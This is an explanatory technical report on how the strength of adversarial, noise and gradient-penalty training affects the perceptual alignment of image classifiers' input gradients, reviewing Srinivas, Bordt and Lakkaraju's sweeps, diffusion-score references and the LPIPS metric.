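# How the strength of adversarial training changes the perceptual alignment of a classifier's gradients

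## Robust training, its strength, and where a classifier's gradient points

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "lorry". The input gradient of a score is its derivative with respect to the pixels. It has one number per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the score changes as that value changes. The input gradient of an ordinary neural network looks like static when displayed as a picture. If the network has been trained to resist small changes to its input, the picture shows the edges and outlines of the object in the photograph. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

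In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) trained classifiers at many strengths of robust training. They reported that the perceptual alignment of the gradients rises up to an intermediate strength and then falls, and they called the falling part "excessive robustness". How general this peak is, and whether the name fits, depends on what the experiments vary and what they measure.

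### Adversarial training and its relatives

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A loss, usually the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, measures how wrong those probabilities are. An input gradient is the derivative of a logit, a probability or the loss with respect to the input, depending on the study. The loss gradient shrinks towards zero as a network grows confident in the right answer, but a logit gradient doesn't necessarily shrink. Srinivas and colleagues differentiate the logits.

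Robust training is a response to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that make a network misclassify them. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, cite a classifier for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, whose accuracy drops from 84% to 0% under attack although the altered photographs look the same to people. The standard remedy is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as two nested problems:

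min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its label, L the loss and E the average over the training data. The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ within radius ε that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the loss is low even under this perturbation.

The radius limits the size of δ, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 at once. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an ℓ2 adversary can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

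Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The cheapest approximation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step of size ε in every pixel value, in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ]

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back into the permitted ball if a step leaves it. For an ℓ2 radius, PGD uses the gradient rescaled to a fixed length instead of its sign. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is the main reason for treating the loss PGD finds as a good approximation of the true maximum.

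Other methods do not search for a worst case. Noise training adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each image and minimises the average loss. Randomized smoothing also uses noise at prediction time, when the classifier averages the network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input x. (Srinivas and colleagues use the name "randomized smoothing" for the training step alone.) A gradient-norm penalty leaves the images unchanged and adds the term λ‖∇ₓf(x)‖² to the loss to discourage large input gradients. A sweep over training strength therefore varies ε, σ or λ, depending on the method.

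### The sheet of natural images

If each image had only three pixel values, every possible image would be a point in a room. Natural images would lie on a thin, curved sheet in that room. This sheet is the data manifold. If a flat card touched the sheet at a photograph of a cat, the directions along the card would make up the tangent space at that image. A small step in one of these directions would lead to another plausible photograph, perhaps of the same cat with its head slightly turned, while a step perpendicular to the card would add static to the original.

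We can colour each point of the sheet by the true probability that an image found there shows a cat. The Bayes classifier returns this colour, and no classifier has a lower error on clean images. It is undefined off the sheet, because no images occur there. Srinivas and colleagues define it everywhere by blurring the data with noise, so that images can occur at every point of the room. A neural network has an output everywhere in the room, but ordinary training barely constrains that output off the sheet, so the network's gradient can point mostly away from the sheet.

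On-manifold sensitivity is how much a classifier's output changes under a small random perturbation inside the tangent space, and off-manifold sensitivity is how much it changes under a perturbation orthogonal to that space. The off-manifold share is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies outside the tangent space. Measuring any of these requires an estimate of the tangent space. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, Srinivas and colleagues obtained one from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The estimated space has 128 dimensions, while each image has 3,072 values, so a gradient pointing in a random direction would have an off-manifold share of about 96%.

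### How researchers found the aligned gradients

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, mainly studied the drawbacks of adversarial training, and their finding about gradients was secondary. They plotted the loss gradient for networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced ImageNet. The gradients looked like noise for standard networks but showed recognisable outlines for adversarially trained ones, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling for display. When the team moved images along the gradient far beyond the training radius, the images began to look like members of another class. Their explanation was that people ignore the permitted perturbations, so a network trained to ignore them too comes to rely on what people rely on. They described these experiments as exploratory and credited Ross and Doshi-Velez,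 who had earlier seen more human-aligned gradients on digits and characters after training with a gradient penalty.

It was then unclear whether robustness in general produced the effect or only adversarial training did. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested this in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* with a network made robust by randomized smoothing instead of adversarial training. They took an ImageNet classifier trained with noise of σ = 0.5, chose a target class, and repeatedly changed an image to raise the smoothed logit of that class, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. Features of the target class appeared in the image. The same procedure on a standard network only made the image grainier.

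Kaur and colleagues also compared σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, an early, informal sweep. At high noise the procedure tended to produce one coherent instance of the target class, while at low noise it scattered fragments of the class across the image. They judged this by eye. Their pictures took many gradient steps to produce, whereas Tsipras and colleagues showed a single gradient at the original image, so a network could do well on one test and poorly on the other.

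Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that training classifiers directly to have aligned gradients made them substantially more robust.

### What a small radius does to the gradient

For small perturbations, adversarial training amounts to a gradient penalty. Write g for the gradient of the loss at x. Close to x the loss is nearly linear:

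L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

The adversary then maximizes g · δ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. By definition, the maximum is ε times the dual norm of g, which depends on the norm used to bound the perturbation.

With an ℓ∞ radius, the best perturbation moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, and the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …) = ε‖g‖₁. With an ℓ2 radius, the best perturbation points along g, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂. For a two-pixel image with g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the ℓ∞ perturbation is (0.1, −0.1) and adds 0.7 to the loss, while the ℓ2 perturbation is (0.06, −0.08) and adds 0.5.

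Training on attacked images therefore minimises, to first order, the ordinary loss plus ε‖g‖₁ for ℓ∞ attacks or ε‖g‖₂ for ℓ2 attacks. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved this for training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, where the penalty's weight is ε/2. They then trained small networks on CIFAR-10, some with explicit gradient penalties and others with attacks. The two methods gave nearly the same curves for gradient size, vulnerability and accuracy, plotted against suitably rescaled strength, even when the attack was seven-step PGD.

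Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed how closely the correspondence holds on ImageNet. They trained one vision transformer on clean images with an ℓ1 gradient penalty matched to a radius of 4/255, and another adversarially with three-step PGD. Against attacks of 1/255, the gradient-penalized model kept 72.04% accuracy and the adversarially trained model 72.46%. At 4/255, they kept 51.58% and 56.12%. The gap widened under stronger attacks but stayed below ten points. The result requires smooth activation functions. In a network with ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, the same penalty ruined clean accuracy and added hardly any robustness.

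Caution is needed when carrying this over to sweeps, because Srinivas and colleagues penalise the squared norm, and they use the gradient of the network's output instead of the loss. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) derives the unsquared gradient penalty from a hard limit on the perturbation, and the squared one from a penalty on the perturbation that grows with the square of its length.

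A squared penalty strongly affects images with large gradients and barely affects those with small ones, so no fixed formula converts a value of λ into a value of ε. These penalties also act only on the length of the gradient. The term ε‖g‖₂ is the same for a gradient that looks like a cat and one of the same length that looks like static. Any change of direction has to come from the ordinary loss, which the network can keep low only by staying sensitive to some features of the image.

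### Why the approximation fails at large radii

The linear approximation ignores curvature. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) shows that if the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the resulting error for an ℓ2 radius ε is at most βε²/2. Doubling the radius therefore doubles the penalty but quadruples this bound. An ℓ∞ perturbation can also be longer than its radius, because changing all d pixel values of an image by ε moves it an ℓ2 distance of √d · ε.

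Training with FGSM, a one-step attack, makes the failure visible because FGSM is exact only where the loss is linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed an FGSM-trained network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby stopped pointing in similar directions. The network had become so nonlinear near the images that FGSM no longer found the harmful perturbations. A random first step postponed the collapse, but only up to a radius of 9/255. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that a later noise-based remedy also fails at larger radii.

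PGD with enough steps avoids this collapse, but large radii cause other problems. Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, point out that at bounds such as 16/255 on CIFAR-10, some permitted perturbations change what a person sees, so the training label is no longer correct. The optimiser can also fail. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that training at large radii from random weights did not lower the adversarial loss, even on the training images, but starting from a network already trained at a smaller radius did.

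These large radii are the interesting part of a sweep because alignment might fall there. Training at these radii constrains the classifier over the whole ball around the clean image, so the gradient at the image itself is only a by-product, and the penalty formula no longer predicts it. A noisy or featureless gradient at these radii could come from too much robustness or from training that went wrong.

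### Comparing strengths between studies

A radius is hard to interpret unless the pixel scale is given. Rescaling pixels from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] doubles every distance, so the same perturbation has twice the radius. Some studies instead divide pixel values by their standard deviation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.225, which turns a radius of 4/255 into about 0.07.

To compare radii across norms, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest matching the typical change per pixel value, so that an ℓ∞ radius of ε corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of √d · ε, where d is the number of values in the image. Tsipras and colleagues used radii of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.314 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, with pixels in [0, 1]. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4. Their ℓ∞ radius therefore corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 4/255 × 55.4 ≈ 0.87, nearly three times the ℓ2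 radius they used. Spread evenly over the image, an ℓ2 change of 0.314 is only about 1.4/255 per value. With pixels in [−1, 1], the ℓ2 radii of 0.87 and 0.314 would be 1.74 and 0.63. This conversion is a rule of thumb, because a real ℓ2 adversary does not change every value equally.

The same factor makes the effect of an ℓ2 radius depend on image size. A radius of 1 allows an average change of about 4.6/255 per value on CIFAR-10, 2.3/255 on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64, and 0.7/255 at 224 × 224. Peaks at the same ℓ2 radius on these datasets would therefore correspond to different visible strengths.

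The attack used in training also matters, because a weak one can leave a network less robust than its nominal radius implies. Srinivas and colleagues used three PGD steps on the 64 × 64 images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 with a randomised one-step attack, stopping before the collapse, and reached 22.24% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training at the same radius.

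Even with a thorough attack, a larger nominal radius need not buy more robustness. Shaeiri and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks whose training ended at different radii:

| Final training radius (ℓ∞) | Clean images | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 | Attack at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

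Of these networks, the one trained at 32/255 is the most robust only against attacks of that size. At 8/255 it does about half as well as the others, mostly because it misclassifies two thirds of clean images. The two stronger networks had only five extra epochs of training, without data augmentation, so better training might narrow the gap. Still, if a sweep reports only ε, readers can't tell how accurate its networks are on clean or attacked images. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes two measures that would help: accuracy under attack at a fixed radius, and the average distance from an image to the nearest point where the predicted class changes.

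### Rising, levelling off or falling

Reports differ on how alignment changes as training strength increases. Early reports suggested that it rises. Kaur and colleagues saw more coherent images at higher noise, and Shaeiri and colleagues described the gradients of their large-radius networks as more interpretable. Both relied on visual inspection. Srinivas and colleagues used a numerical measure and a wider range of strengths, and reported a decline.

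There is reason to expect some loss when adversarial training is strong. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification task with one feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others that are each only weakly informative. Combining the weak features gives almost perfect accuracy, but a small ℓ∞ perturbation can reverse all of them together. Any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under attack. The Bayes classifier for this task is therefore not robust, and robust training has to move away from it. The toy task does not show whether a person would recognise the discarded features in a photograph.

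The answer matters in practice because researchers already use robust networks as a source of perceptual information. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to define a distance between images, on the grounds that their gradients follow the data manifold. If alignment peaks at some strength of adversarial training, that strength is a setting to tune. More robustness does not bring networks closer to people on every measure. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared 17 robust ImageNet classifiers and found no sign that the more robust ones agreed better with human judgements of category, though it tested the networks' answers and not their gradients. Comparing gradients across training strengths requires a reference image, and Srinivas and colleagues took theirs from a diffusion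 model's estimate of the score, the direction in which an image becomes more probable.

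## Similarity between a classifier's gradient and the score of the data

A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. To do this well, the model has to move a noisy image towards more probable images, so it contains an estimate of the score.

### From a denoiser to a score

The density of natural images has no usable gradient, because it is zero everywhere off the data manifold. In *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) therefore add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value and write p(x; σ) for the density of the noisy images. This density is positive everywhere, and its score at level σ is ∇ₓ log p(x; σ).

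Nobody can compute p(x; σ) for photographs, but a denoiser gives its score. A denoiser D(x, σ) takes a noisy image x and returns a guess at the clean one. The denoiser with the lowest average squared error returns the mean of all clean images that could have produced x, weighted by how probable each is given x. The noisy density is a sum of Gaussian bells, one around each clean image y, and the slope of each bell at x is its height times (y − x)/σ². Adding up the slopes and dividing by p(x; σ) gives

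∇ₓ log p(x; σ) = (D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

If a pixel value is 0.60 and the denoiser returns 0.55 at σ = 0.5, the score for that pixel is −0.05/0.25 = −0.2.

The formula is exact for the best possible denoiser, but for a trained network it is a heuristic, as *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it. Srinivas and colleagues use the diffusion models of Karras and colleagues, with σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on ImageNet at 64 × 64, and evaluate the formula at the image being classified. That image is an unusual input for the denoiser. Noise of 0.5 per value moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 28, and during training at this noise level the network receives only images displaced by roughly that much. Given a clean photograph, it will tend to remove fine detail as if that detail were noise. D(x, σ) − x is then largely a picture of the removed detail, which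 is probably why these scores look like outline drawings.

### Why the score stands in for the Bayes classifier

Srinivas and colleagues would have preferred to compare each network with the Bayes classifier. By Bayes' rule, log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x). The class frequency p(y) does not depend on the image, so it disappears on differentiation. The gradient of log p(x) is the average of the class scores, weighted by the class probabilities. Hence

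∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇ log p(x|j)

The Bayes classifier's gradient is the score of class y minus the average score over all classes. Srinivas and colleagues keep only the first term. They justify this simplification by arguing that all the terms are tangent to the data manifold, and they list it among the limitations of their work.

A shared tangent space is a weak guarantee of similarity, since two vectors in a 128-dimensional space can easily be at right angles. Suppose a two-pixel image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, with a cat score of (3, 1) and a dog score of (3, −1). The average score is (3, 0), so the Bayes gradient for "cat" is (0, 1). The cat score points mostly along the first pixel, where the Bayes gradient is zero, so the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.32.

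The subtraction removes whatever the classes have in common. Srinivas and colleagues rely on this in their theory, where a background that is independent of the class cancels out of the Bayes gradient. That background remains in the score, so a network with exactly the Bayes classifier's gradient would not get the highest possible gradient-score similarity.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a better reason for comparing a classifier's gradient with the score. For a class i with logit fᵢ, the softmax divides exp(fᵢ) by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the joint density of image and class in place of exp(fᵢ). One can therefore read each logit as a log density plus a constant, and its gradient as the score of that class. The score is then the right target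 for a logit gradient, and nothing needs to be subtracted. However, ordinary training does not force the logits to be log densities.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Adding an arbitrary function g(x) to all of a trained classifier's logits multiplies each exponential in the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities and the loss therefore stay the same at every image, but every logit gradient gains the term ∇g. With a suitable g, the gradients could look like a recognisable cat or pure static. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logit gradients may carry no information about how the network classifies. Adversarial training and noise training do not remove this ambiguity, because they evaluate the same loss at perturbed images, where g also cancels.

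The ambiguity is worst in the main CIFAR-10 comparison, where Srinivas and colleagues sum the gradients of all ten logits and compare the result with the score of a diffusion model that is not conditioned on class. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so subtracting the average logit from each one leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. However, the ten logits then sum to zero everywhere, which makes the summed gradient zero as well. Cross-entropy therefore does not constrain the summed gradient.

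The experiments use ResNets, whose last layer is linear, with one row of weights for each of the ten classes. The gradients of the cross-entropy loss with respect to these rows always sum to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the rows at its random initial value, apart from any shrinkage by weight decay. The summed logit gradient is therefore a randomly weighted mixture of the gradients of the network's features. It can show what kind of features the network has learned, but not which of them count as evidence for a class. It is also not quite the right counterpart of the class-free score, because if the logits are log densities, that score is the average of the logit gradients weighted by the class probabilities.

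In practice, the choice seems to matter less than this suggests. Srinivas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison using the predicted class's logit and a diffusion model that takes the class as an input, and found no qualitative difference in the results.

Srinivas and Fleuret also have evidence that some kinds of training bring logits closer to log densities. They trained four networks on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. They trained one normally, one with a penalty on the norm of its logit gradients, one with score matching, which fits the logit gradients to the score of the data, and one with a reversed version of score matching designed to worsen that fit. Srinivas and Fleuret then changed random inputs to raise a class's logit and used a separately trained classifier to classify the resulting images.

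| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images classified as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The gradient-norm penalty did better than the method designed for the purpose. Srinivas and Fleuret call this result surprising and do not explain it. The two networks with the best generated images also had the most perceptually aligned gradients. A penalty on logit gradients constrains g, because adding ∇g changes the norm. The experiment therefore supports the comparison for gradient-penalised networks. For adversarial and noise training, any constraint on g has to come from the architecture and the optimiser.

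A comparison can avoid the ambiguity altogether by using ∇f_y − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ, the gradient of the network's log probability, in which g cancels. Its proper reference is the full Bayes gradient, which a diffusion model with class inputs can supply. Write D(x, σ, j) for its denoised image given class j. The image x cancels when one subtracts the scores, leaving

( D(x, σ, y) − Σⱼ p(j|x) D(x, σ, j) ) / σ²

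This gradient is the difference between the image denoised as class y and the average of the images denoised as each class. Computing it requires class probabilities and one denoising per class, which takes little compute for ten classes but much more for 1,000. The loss values don't fully determine even this gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a ripple of height ε and frequency m changes the loss by at most ε but can change each entry of the gradient by mε.

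### What LPIPS measures

Srinivas and colleagues compare a gradient with a score by treating both as images and measuring the distance between them with Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). Zhang, Isola and colleagues built this distance from the internal activations of an image classifier in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). Srinivas and colleagues use the version based on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers.

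Each layer produces a grid of positions, with a list of feature values, called channels, at every position. LPIPS first rescales each list to length one. At a position with two channels, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and so does (6, 8), so only the relative strength of the features counts. It then takes the difference between the two pictures' lists at the same position, multiplies each channel by a learned weight, and squares and adds the results. Finally it averages over positions and sums over layers:

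d(a, b) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₕ,w ‖wₗ ⊙ (âₗₕw − b̂ₗₕw)‖²

Here Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of layer l's grid, â and b̂ are the rescaled lists at position (h, w), wₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Identical pictures have distance 0. Srinivas and colleagues plot 1 − d, so higher values mean greater similarity. The formula doesn't cap d at 1, so 1 − d is not a percentage of agreement.

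Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements. People saw a 64 × 64 patch of a photograph and two distorted copies of it, and chose the copy closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, shifts, compression and the errors of image-processing networks. AlexNet's features without fitted weights scored an average of 68.9% agreement with people's choices over six test sets, compared with 63.2% for Euclidean distance between pixels and 73.9% for people against one another.

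### Gradients are not photographs

A gradient image is an unusual input for a metric built this way. The instructions in openEuler's *python lpips* specify colour images with values between −1 and 1. A gradient has positive and negative values but no natural range, so the user has to choose a scale. The paper by Srinivas and colleagues describes the metric but gives no rule for rescaling gradients.

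The rescaling rule could affect the shape of the curve. Robust training shrinks gradients, so without rescaling, the gradients of strongly trained networks would be close to uniform grey, and similarity would partly depend on gradient length. Stretching each gradient to fill the pixel range removes this dependence, but a single extreme pixel can then reduce the contrast among the other pixels. A third option is to clip extreme values before stretching. A peak that appeared under all three rules would be much more convincing than one shown under an unstated rule.

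*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that applying LPIPS to 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images without enlarging them biases the distance through artefacts at the image boundary. The paper therefore enlarges every image to 224 pixels. The artefacts arise because, in the common implementation of AlexNet, a 32-pixel image leaves a 7 × 7 grid after the first layer and a single position in each of the last three, where padding contributes much of the input.

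LPIPS is also less general than its wide use suggests. *PerceptNet* (2019) found that networks trained on the judgements of Zhang and colleagues did poorly on other perceptual datasets, and that networks trained on those datasets did poorly on Zhang's. *CLPIPS* (2026) cites evidence that existing metrics agree only moderately with people's similarity rankings of regenerated images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) describes LPIPS as vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations, and cites newer metrics that better match people's judgements of pose, shape and number of objects. None of these studies used gradient images.

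There is still a fair case for using LPIPS here. Fitting its weights improved AlexNet's agreement with human judgements by only 0.3 percentage points on the outputs of real image-processing algorithms, so most of the metric's behaviour comes from AlexNet's general-purpose features. Those features respond to edges and textures, which gradient images also contain. AlexNet's age alone is not a defect, since *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers gave worse perceptual scores. Every network in a sweep is also scored with the same metric, so a constant bias would shift the whole curve without creating a peak.

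A bias in LPIPS that varies with training strength could make the measured similarity rise and fall. LPIPS compares deep features, and Zhang and colleagues observed that these appear more sensitive to blur than an older similarity measure. If gradients become coarser as training strengthens, LPIPS may respond to a mismatch in sharpness even where the outlines agree. One simple control is to compare each gradient with the score of a different image. Any rise and fall that remains after this swap must come from general texture, because the objects no longer match.

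### Towards the manifold or along it

Srinivas and colleagues treat the score as tangent to the data manifold, but the score of noisy data is exactly tangent only in special cases. If the clean images lie on a flat sheet and x sits a distance n above it, the noisy density falls off as a Gaussian in the perpendicular direction. The score then has a perpendicular part of length n/σ², pointing back to the sheet. This part is zero for an image exactly on the sheet. Real photographs contain some camera noise and compression error, so their scores have a perpendicular part, which becomes 25 times larger when σ falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

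Curvature adds a perpendicular part to the score even for a clean image. If the images lie evenly along a circle of radius R, with σ much smaller than R, the denoiser returns an average over a short arc around x. This average lies inside the circle, at a depth of about σ²/(2R). Dividing this depth by σ² gives a score of length about 1/(2R) that points at the centre. The score has no component along the circle, because all images on the circle are equally probable. On a sheet with many dimensions, the curvature in each direction contributes to the perpendicular part.

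A different problem arises at very large σ, where a gradient can resemble the score without containing any information about which features separate the classes. Karras and colleagues show that the best denoiser's output approaches the average image of the dataset as the noise grows. The score then approaches (average image − x)/σ², which is essentially a faint photographic negative of x.

These effects limit what gradient-score similarity can show about the manifold, but Srinivas and colleagues do not rely on it for that. They measure on-manifold and off-manifold sensitivity separately, using tangent spaces from an autoencoder. The same tangent spaces could be used to remove the perpendicular part of each score before the LPIPS comparison. The full Bayes gradient can also remove this part, because it subtracts one class score from the other. If cats and dogs lie on the same circle, both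 scores have the same inward part for small σ, so it cancels.

### Matching noise levels

The choice of σ raises a more serious difficulty, which is easiest to see for noise training. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise added during training. The network receives z = x + n, where n is the noise, and has to predict the label of x. For any given z, the average cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs the true probability of each class among all the noisy images that land on z. If training succeeds fully, the network's output is therefore

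q(y|z) = p(y) p(z|y; s) / Σⱼ p(j) p(z|j; s)

where p(z|y; s) is the density of class y after adding noise of level s. This is the Bayes classifier for the noisy data. Differentiating its logarithm as before gives

∇ log q(y|z) = ∇ log p(z|y; s) − Σⱼ q(j|z) ∇ log p(z|j; s)

Every term on the right-hand side is a score at noise level s, so the ideal network's gradient changes over a sweep of s. It should match the reference at σ = s, but Srinivas and colleagues hold σ fixed.

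A fixed reference can produce a peak even when every network in the sweep is ideal. Consider two-pixel images in two equally common classes, with means (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, −1). Within each class the pixels vary independently, with variances 0.01 and 1. The first pixel is a fine feature that small noise destroys, while the second is a coarse feature that survives. Noise of level s adds s² to both variances, and the ideal gradient points in the direction

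( 0.1/(0.01 + s²), 1/(1 + s²) )

Without noise, the gradient lies almost entirely along the fine pixel, and at s = 1 it lies almost entirely along the coarse pixel. The table shows the cosine between the ideal gradient for each training level s and the Bayes gradient at a reference level σ.

| Training noise s | Reference σ = 0.1 | Reference σ = 0.3 | Reference σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
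| 0.1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.996 |

With the reference at σ = 0.3, similarity rises from 0.80 to 1 and then falls to 0.75 as s increases. The classifiers at s = 1 and s = 3 are each optimal for their own noise, so the fall is not due to a training failure. With the reference at σ = 1, the peak moves to s = 1. The Bayes classifier for clean images (top row) never has the highest similarity.

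Cosine similarity makes the example easy to compute, but any measure that is highest for identical pictures would also peak at s = σ. The argument applies less exactly to real sweeps, where the reference is a score rather than a full Bayes gradient and the trained networks are not ideal. A similar effect is likely with the gradient-norm penalty, which corresponds to noise training when the noise is small. Adversarial training has no such formula for its optimum, because the adversary does not draw its perturbations from a fixed distribution. A larger radius may still favour coarse features over fine ones, in which case matching would work similarly.

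Srinivas and colleagues chose σ to make the scores look as good as possible, before running any LPIPS comparison, so they did not tune it to obtain a peak. Matching could still cause the peak, because any fixed σ favours some training strength. If it does, the peak in noise training should lie near s = σ once both are on the same pixel scale, and it should shift when σ changes.

To test this, one would measure each network's similarity to scores at many noise levels and arrange the results in a grid like the table above, with a row for each training strength and a column for each σ. If matching is responsible, the highest values in noise training will lie along the diagonal. If the peak instead reflects a property of the networks, it will occur at the same training strength in every column. Some scores may be easier to resemble than others, so similarities should be compared only within a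 column or after subtracting the similarity obtained with swapped images.

Both causes could operate together. To separate them, one can subtract that baseline and compare the networks' similarities, each at its own best σ. If similarity still declines at high training strength, the remaining decline cannot come from holding σ fixed. *Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data* similarly avoids relying on a single σ when comparing images, by defining a distance from denoising errors over a range of noise levels.

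## The training sweeps in which similarity rises and then falls

Srinivas and colleagues say they were the first to compare the gradients of robust classifiers with separately estimated scores. They used four image datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, ImageNet at its usual size, and handwritten digits with an added letter. They report a peak in similarity only on the first two.

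### Four ways of training on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10 they trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, in four ways. Three are familiar: a gradient-norm penalty, noise training and PGD with an ℓ2 radius. The fourth, a smoothness penalty, adds this term to the loss:

λ · E‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖²

Here n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, and f(x) is the list of the network's outputs for the clean image. The penalty is large if the noise changes the outputs a lot. The sweep varies λ and keeps s fixed.

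When the noise is small, the smoothness penalty is nearly the same as the gradient-norm penalty, because the change in an output is approximately g · n, where g is that output's gradient. The average of (g · n)² over the noise is s²‖g‖². With g = (3, 4) and s = 0.1, the average squared change is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. A smoothness penalty of weight λ therefore acts like a gradient-norm penalty of weight λs². With larger noise the two penalties differ, because the smoothness penalty depends on the network's outputs some distance from the image, while the gradient-norm penalty depends only on the gradient at the image.

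Each network trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, started at 0.025 and fell tenfold after 150 epochs and again after 175. The reference for every network was the score from a diffusion model without class inputs, at σ = 0.5.

Gradient-score similarity rises gradually with training strength, peaks at an intermediate strength, and then declines. Networks near the peak still classify accurately, but accuracy drops steeply at higher strengths. Srinivas and colleagues describe this pattern in their text for three of the four training methods. Their appendix shows example gradients for all four, including some from very strongly trained networks for each method.

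The results appear as plotted curves, and neither the text nor the training details list the strengths used, the accuracies, or the similarity at the peak and at the two ends. This makes it hard to tell whether the methods peak at networks with similar accuracy. Accuracy would be a natural basis for comparing them, since ε, σ and λ have no common scale.

### How much of the peak could be chance

The CIFAR-10 curves show the mean and deviation over ten random seeds. The seeds matter here because a maximum in the middle of a curve is weak evidence of a decline. If similarity rose and then stayed level over the five strongest settings, random error would still make one of the five look best, and four times out of five it wouldn't be the strongest setting. The curve would then appear to peak and fall.

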